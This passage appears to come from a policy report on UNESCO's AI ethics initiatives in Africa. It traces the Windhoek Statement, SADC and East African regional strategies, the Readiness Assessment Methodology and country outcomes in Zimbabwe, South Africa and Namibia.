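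Acceptance by SADC would have extended the Statement beyond the countries that had adopted it and given it the support of a permanent secretariat. SADC's report of the ministers' meeting in Kinshasa on 23 June 2023 says that they "commended" UNESCO and Namibia for organising the forum. It does not say that they accepted or endorsed the Statement, although the item just before says they "endorsed" UNESCO's recommendations on open science. The difference may only be loose drafting. *Solidarity Statement* (Kateera, 2025), a speech by one of SADC's deputy executive secretaries, records that the same ministers told the secretariat to prepare regional guidelines on AI ethics with UNESCO, so they acted on the subject whether or not they formally accepted the Windhoek Statement.

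South Africa and Mauritius do not appear in SADC's list of the 11 countries represented in Kinshasa. Both were near the top of the continent's readiness rankings in 2020 and were among the countries that had agreed to send the Statement there. The meeting still took a decision, but two of the governments best placed to help the others were missing from the discussion.

The choice of ministers had another drawback. Education and science ministers could act on the Statement's proposals for teaching and research, but data protection and broadband usually belong to other departments. CIPIT notes that in Namibia the ICT ministry carries out digital policy and the Office of the Prime Minister manages data policy for the public sector. Choosing these ministers makes sense because a higher education ministry had hosted the forum, and the Kinshasa meeting also considered SADC's draft digital strategy.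 Even so, a minister who accepted the Statement there might have had to persuade a colleague at home to carry out its most specific recommendation.

### Comparison with the Benguérir Declaration

Fewer countries backed the Windhoek Statement than the Benguérir Declaration, but its government backing was more direct. It is unclear how many of the participants in Benguérir represented governments. In Windhoek, ministers endorsed the text, and at least the proposals on education fell within their own departments. By MISA's count, the ministers came from only seven of Africa's 54 countries.

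The two texts differ less in how specific they are. Passing a data protection law is a clearer task than most of the Benguérir requests, though the request to put AI into national strategies was about as easy to check. Much of the rest of the Windhoek Statement, on skills, education and local values, repeated Benguérir. The Statement could, however, refer to the Recommendation, which did not exist at the time of the Benguérir forum, instead of setting out ethical principles from the beginning. The summaries of the Statement do not include the Benguérir request to use technology against terrorism and extremism. They do not mention jobs either, even though Kandjii-Murangi had made youth unemployment one of her main reasons for wanting AI.

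The Statement had a much better route to action than the Benguérir call for regional forums. The summaries give no date for those forums, and the first opened 45 months after the call. The Windhoek participants chose an existing committee that was due to meet the following year, and it took up the subject nine months after the Windhoek forum.

Tapo and colleagues are scornful of such forums, complaining that AI meetings in expensive hotels produce recommendations that have no effect on local people, most of whom never hear of them. They do not measure this lack of effect or single out Windhoek. Yet their table on Namibia lists the Windhoek Statement as the government's only concrete action. That description is generous, because the Statement is non-binding and others still had to carry it out.

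## What regional bodies and governments did next

### From Kinshasa to a regional AI strategy

At their meeting in Kinshasa in June 2023, SADC's ministers asked the secretariat to draft AI ethics guidelines with UNESCO. They also asked it to develop a regional programme of action on AI, which donors and private companies would help to carry out, Kateera told the region's parliamentarians in June 2025. SADC (2023) mentioned neither task in its report of the meeting, but Kateera cited the decision by its number, which suggests that she was working from an official record. She said that the work had begun but gave no date for a draft.

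She also announced a model policy and regulatory framework for AI that would help governments take a common approach. The secretariat was still planning it almost three years after the Windhoek forum.

A year later, Daily News' *Sadc develops regional AI strategy* (2026) reported from Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, that SADC had begun to develop a regional AI strategy and a regulatory framework. ITWeb Africa's *Southern Africa advances AI governance* reported the same news from Malawi's ICT ministry. The regulatory framework is presumably the one Kateera had announced, but it is unclear whether the ethics guidelines became part of it or remained a separate project.

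SADC's ministers for transport, ICT, information and meteorology met in Bulawayo on 26 June 2026. SADC's account of the meeting (2026) mentions the responsible adoption of AI to improve infrastructure planning and services, but no regional AI strategy. A round table the day before dealt mainly with air transport and climate-resilient infrastructure. Participants also discussed AI for climate forecasting and predictive maintenance, along with its ethics and regulation, according to allAfrica's *SADC Pushes for Liberalised Air Transport and Climate-Resilient Infrastructure* (2026). In August the region's leaders met in eThekwini, South Africa, and advanced legal instruments on governance, development finance, tourism and movement, and cross-border crime, according to SAnews' *SADC strengthens regional cooperation through new legal instruments* (2026). The secretariat was therefore probably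 still drafting the AI strategy in late 2026, four years after Windhoek.

AI had at least reached the ICT ministers, whom the route through Kinshasa had bypassed. But several bodies now share the work. The SADC Parliamentary Forum, a body of national parliamentarians, has its own draft model law on AI. ZBC News' *SADC PF Symposium urges region to embrace AI with responsible regulation* reports calls for the Forum to finish it. According to ITWeb Africa's *SADC puts spotlight on AI data governance*, governments discussed common data policies at a workshop in Harare whose partners included UNESCO, the World Bank and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments.

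The SADC strategy has so many sponsors that nobody will be able to attribute the finished version to UNESCO alone. The 2023 directive is the best evidence of UNESCO's influence because it named UNESCO as a partner. The model policy is weaker evidence because Kateera said only that the secretariat would align it with global and continental frameworks.

### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO worked more directly with individual countries through the RAM. The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI required UNESCO to develop this method, which it launched in Prague in December 2022, three months after participants in Windhoek discussed it. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out a procedure that each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget.

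UNESCO first seeks support from senior politicians, because the assessors need access to ministries. It also sets up a national team, which ideally includes UNESCO staff, the country's National Commission, the ministry responsible for AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's help. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and they agree on a timetable. The team may hold a workshop halfway through to deal with missing information, and it presents a draft report to a wider group at a final workshop. UNESCO then publishes the country report, which includes a roadmap identifying the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. The government can ask for another assessment later to measure its progress.

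Some questions have numerical answers, such as the share of the population with electricity, the gap between men's and women's internet access, and the distance to the nearest data centre. Public datasets supply many of these figures. Other questions need judgement. If the country has an AI strategy, the team links to it and says whether it has a detailed implementation plan, a budget, a body in charge and provisions for monitoring. The team also says whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service.

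This procedure would probably have prevented the worst errors in the 2020 survey. A culture ministry would not have answered alone for Equatorial Guinea, and respondents who had to link to a strategy could not easily have reported one that did not exist. The RAM's weakness is that it is close to the government under assessment. Officials sit on the team, UNESCO depends on their goodwill, and the roadmap is supposed to reflect the country's own priorities. UNESCO also uses the results to decide what training and advice to offer, so it still has an interest in finding needs it can meet.

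### Six countries in Southern Africa

UNESCO's *Landscape Study of AI Policies and Use in Southern Africa* (2022), which did not use the RAM, covered Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. One aim was to show that organisations there already used AI in many fields, in answer to people who thought it too early to discuss AI ethics in the region. The RAM pilots then covered six of the nine countries, all except Eswatini, Lesotho and Zambia.

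African researchers did much of this work, using UNESCO's method. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation whose observatory covers the continent, says it led the RAM in nine countries in 2024.

By June 2025 UNESCO and the six governments had carried out all the pilots, Kateera said, and the country reports contained policy recommendations. The governments' actions afterwards varied a great deal.

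Zimbabwe has the clearest link between an assessment and a policy. The OECD's database entry, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026), states that the RAM informed the strategy, along with consultations in Harare, Bulawayo and Masvingo. The strategy provides for a National AI Council, an implementation office, public dashboards and annual reviews. The RAM's questions cover these kinds of arrangement, but they are also common in other countries' strategies, so they don't prove that the drafters took them from UNESCO.

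At the launch in March 2026, the UN's resident coordinator, Edward Kallon, counted the RAM report among the strategy's "foundational bricks", along with Zimbabwe's own ICT strategy and its Smart Zimbabwe 2030 plan, UN Zimbabwe reports. President Mnangagwa said that the strategy must be "home-grown". Each man had a reason to prefer his own account of the strategy, but both may be right, because a government can use an outside assessment and still choose its own priorities. Mnangagwa's priorities included putting the Data Protection Act into operation, and the strategy's target sectors include defence and security, so Tabani Moyo's 2021 warning about surveillance is still relevant.

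Zimbabwe's cabinet followed the strategy with a National AI Charter, which it had approved by 20 November 2026. According to *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026), the charter contains the ethical principles that will guide the strategy.

South Africa had much less success, and still had no clear AI policy in June 2026. Its communications department published a draft in the official gazette of 10 April 2026. The draft's text describes it as a "work-in-progress", according to UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the same month, after his department confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the text, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*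 (2026). The decision was announced by Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, now a minister in the president's office, who had asked in 2021 how African governments could regulate AI without a clear policy.

Zambia was not among the six pilot countries, yet it launched its AI strategy 16 months before Zimbabwe, so a government can write a strategy without a RAM. South Africa had a RAM but failed to produce a usable policy. These few cases can't show how much the assessments helped. The official evaluation of Priority Africa can't either, because it covers only the years before the RAM existed.

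### Namibia, from the forum to an AI institute

Namibia held a national consultation in 2023, the year after it hosted the Windhoek forum. Terblanché reports in *Namibia will focus on ethical AI development under UNESCO’s guidance* that more than 80 people from government, universities, companies and civil society discussed a roadmap for the ethical use of AI. Alfred van Kent, the senior official at the higher education ministry, objected that many technologies came from abroad, from developers who knew little about Namibian cultures and languages. Ndhikwa, reporting for the national broadcaster, wrote that the Windhoek Statement had paved the way for the roadmap. Japan financed a RAM pilot project for Southern and Eastern Africa that included Namibia.

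Kadhila (2024) reported in *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia* that the assessment survey was under way in April 2024. In June 2025 Anicia Peters, head of the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology, presented the results at a UNESCO forum in Bangkok, according to Future Media News' *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness* (2025). The assessment report came out in Windhoek that August.

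Its legal findings were mostly about what Namibia lacked. The country had no AI strategy, and the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation also mentions a lack of laws on how public bodies should buy AI systems. Several ministries and agencies had overlapping responsibilities for digital policy, and CIPIT warns that they could duplicate one another's work. *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026) reports that Namibia lacked comprehensive laws on cybersecurity and data protection.

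In 2023 only 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools, about 65 per cent, had an internet connection. Peters and colleagues add that 3G mobile coverage stood at 92.7 per cent, but only 64.4 per cent of the population used the internet. Coverage was evidently not the only obstacle. The Brief's *Policy and infrastructure gaps found in Namibia’s AI readiness* (2025) reports that rural areas still had problems with electricity, and that broadband, devices and digital skills were scarce in poorer places. It also reports that few people knew much about AI and that the media and civil society had limited capacity to examine it critically.

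The report recommended a national AI strategy, an advisory council drawn from different groups, better data governance and investment in infrastructure. Van der Walt notes in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* that the report also called for a national AI institute and suggested including indigenous languages in local AI strategies.

Peters's commission took on the strategy. It had already set up an AI working group, with committees on research, data and skills, which had contributed to the RAM. In early 2026 the strategy was still unfinished.

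The commission opened Namibia's national AI institute on 23 September 2026. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) links the institute's design to the gaps that Namibia's own assessment had found. In October the cabinet told the ICT ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants may use AI, according to *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants* (Shiimi, 2026). Three bodies were now writing AI policy, so the coordination problem that CIPIT describes remained.

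Lameck Amugongo, a Namibian AI specialist who took part in the 2023 consultation as a university lecturer, says the RAM contributed little. In *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*, published in The Namibian, he argues that many of the RAM's recommendations repeat those of President Geingob's task force on the fourth industrial revolution, including those on an AI institute, digital skills and ethical governance. He would have spent the money on electricity and computer labs for 14 rural schools a year, or 70 over five years.

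UNESCO did not originate the idea for the institute. Peters and colleagues, who helped to lead Namibia's AI work, confirm that the task force recommended one in 2022, and the national development plan for 2025 to 2031 also calls for an AI research centre. The RAM may still have helped to get the institute built, since the institute opened 13 months after the report's launch and four years after the task force's recommendation, but the development plan could explain the timing equally well.

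Amugongo's other objections are less convincing. He points out that OpenAI built ChatGPT without a readiness assessment, but a company, unlike a government, does not have to decide which schools to connect or which laws to pass. He also thinks the report confuses AI policy with data protection. The two are distinct, but a clinic that trains a diagnostic system on patients' records needs rules for those records, and Namibia had not passed them. His comparison with rural schools is stronger, although Japan financed the pilot and might not have paid for computer labs instead.

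### Rabat, Nairobi and the African Union

UNESCO held two more forums in June 2024. The first, in Rabat from 3 to 5 June, continued its partnership with the Moroccan university that had hosted the Benguérir forum. Participants adopted the African Consensus on Artificial Intelligence. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Africa Adopts Consensus on Artificial Intelligence for the Continent*, the consensus's three principles are a global and inclusive framework for governing AI, the use of AI for public services and the common good of Africans, and development based on ethics and human rights. The discussions also produced more practical recommendations, including building infrastructure, creating more datasets in African languages and keeping skilled people from leaving the continent (UNESCO, 2024).

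UNESCO, Morocco and the university's AI Movement centre also signed an agreement that made the centre a Category 2 Centre, an institution that works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of it. UNESCO and the centre aimed to train 5,000 African civil servants in three years. This commitment was firmer than any in the summaries of the Benguérir Declaration because it had a number, a deadline and an institution to do the work. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the centre's head, hoped AI would help Africa make a long-awaited economic "frog leap", though experts at the first forum had warned against waiting for one.

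The second forum took place in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June, with ministers or their representatives from Comoros, Djibouti, Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Seychelles, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda. GCED Clearinghouse's *UNESCO-Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence* puts attendance at around 400 in person and up to 850 online, while UNESCO (2024) gives a total of around 500. The forum adopted the Nairobi Statement by consensus. The Statement called for a coordination mechanism in East Africa, welcomed the use of the RAM there and backed the African Union's continental AI strategy. Kenya also presented East Africa's first RAM report at the forum.

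The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, a few weeks after the Nairobi forum. Kateera describes it as a framework for a harmonised, ethical and inclusive approach to AI that emphasises solutions developed in Africa. It calls for faster progress on infrastructure, skills, datasets, innovation and research. Much of this overlaps with the Benguérir and Windhoek texts, and in Nairobi Amani Abou-Zeid, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, thanked UNESCO for supporting the strategy's development. The influence probably ran in both directions, because the African Union had a working group drafting a common strategy by early 2021, before the Windhoek forum and before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation.

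Governments also have more reason to follow the African Union's strategy, because it comes from the continent's own political organisation. At a later forum in Cape Town, African ministers and ICT leaders built on the strategy and on an African AI Declaration that 49 of the union's member states had endorsed, according to IT-Online. They wanted shared computing power, AI models in local languages and more training. A government that now adopts such aims could be following UNESCO, the African Union or both.

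East Africa has moved faster than SADC on a regional strategy. Ministers of the East African Community, a bloc that includes Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, adopted a declaration on AI in Kigali on 1 April 2026 (Benamara, 2026, *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development*). The Community has since validated a strategy for 2026 to 2031, according to ITWeb Africa's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy*. Ministers had a draft before them in November (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*), so they had probably not yet given the strategy final approval.

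The strategy might provide some of the coordination called for in the Nairobi Statement, but it would not cover most of the countries at that forum. Of the countries there, only Kenya, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda belong to the East African Community. Comoros, Madagascar, Mauritius and Seychelles belong to SADC, and Djibouti belongs to neither.
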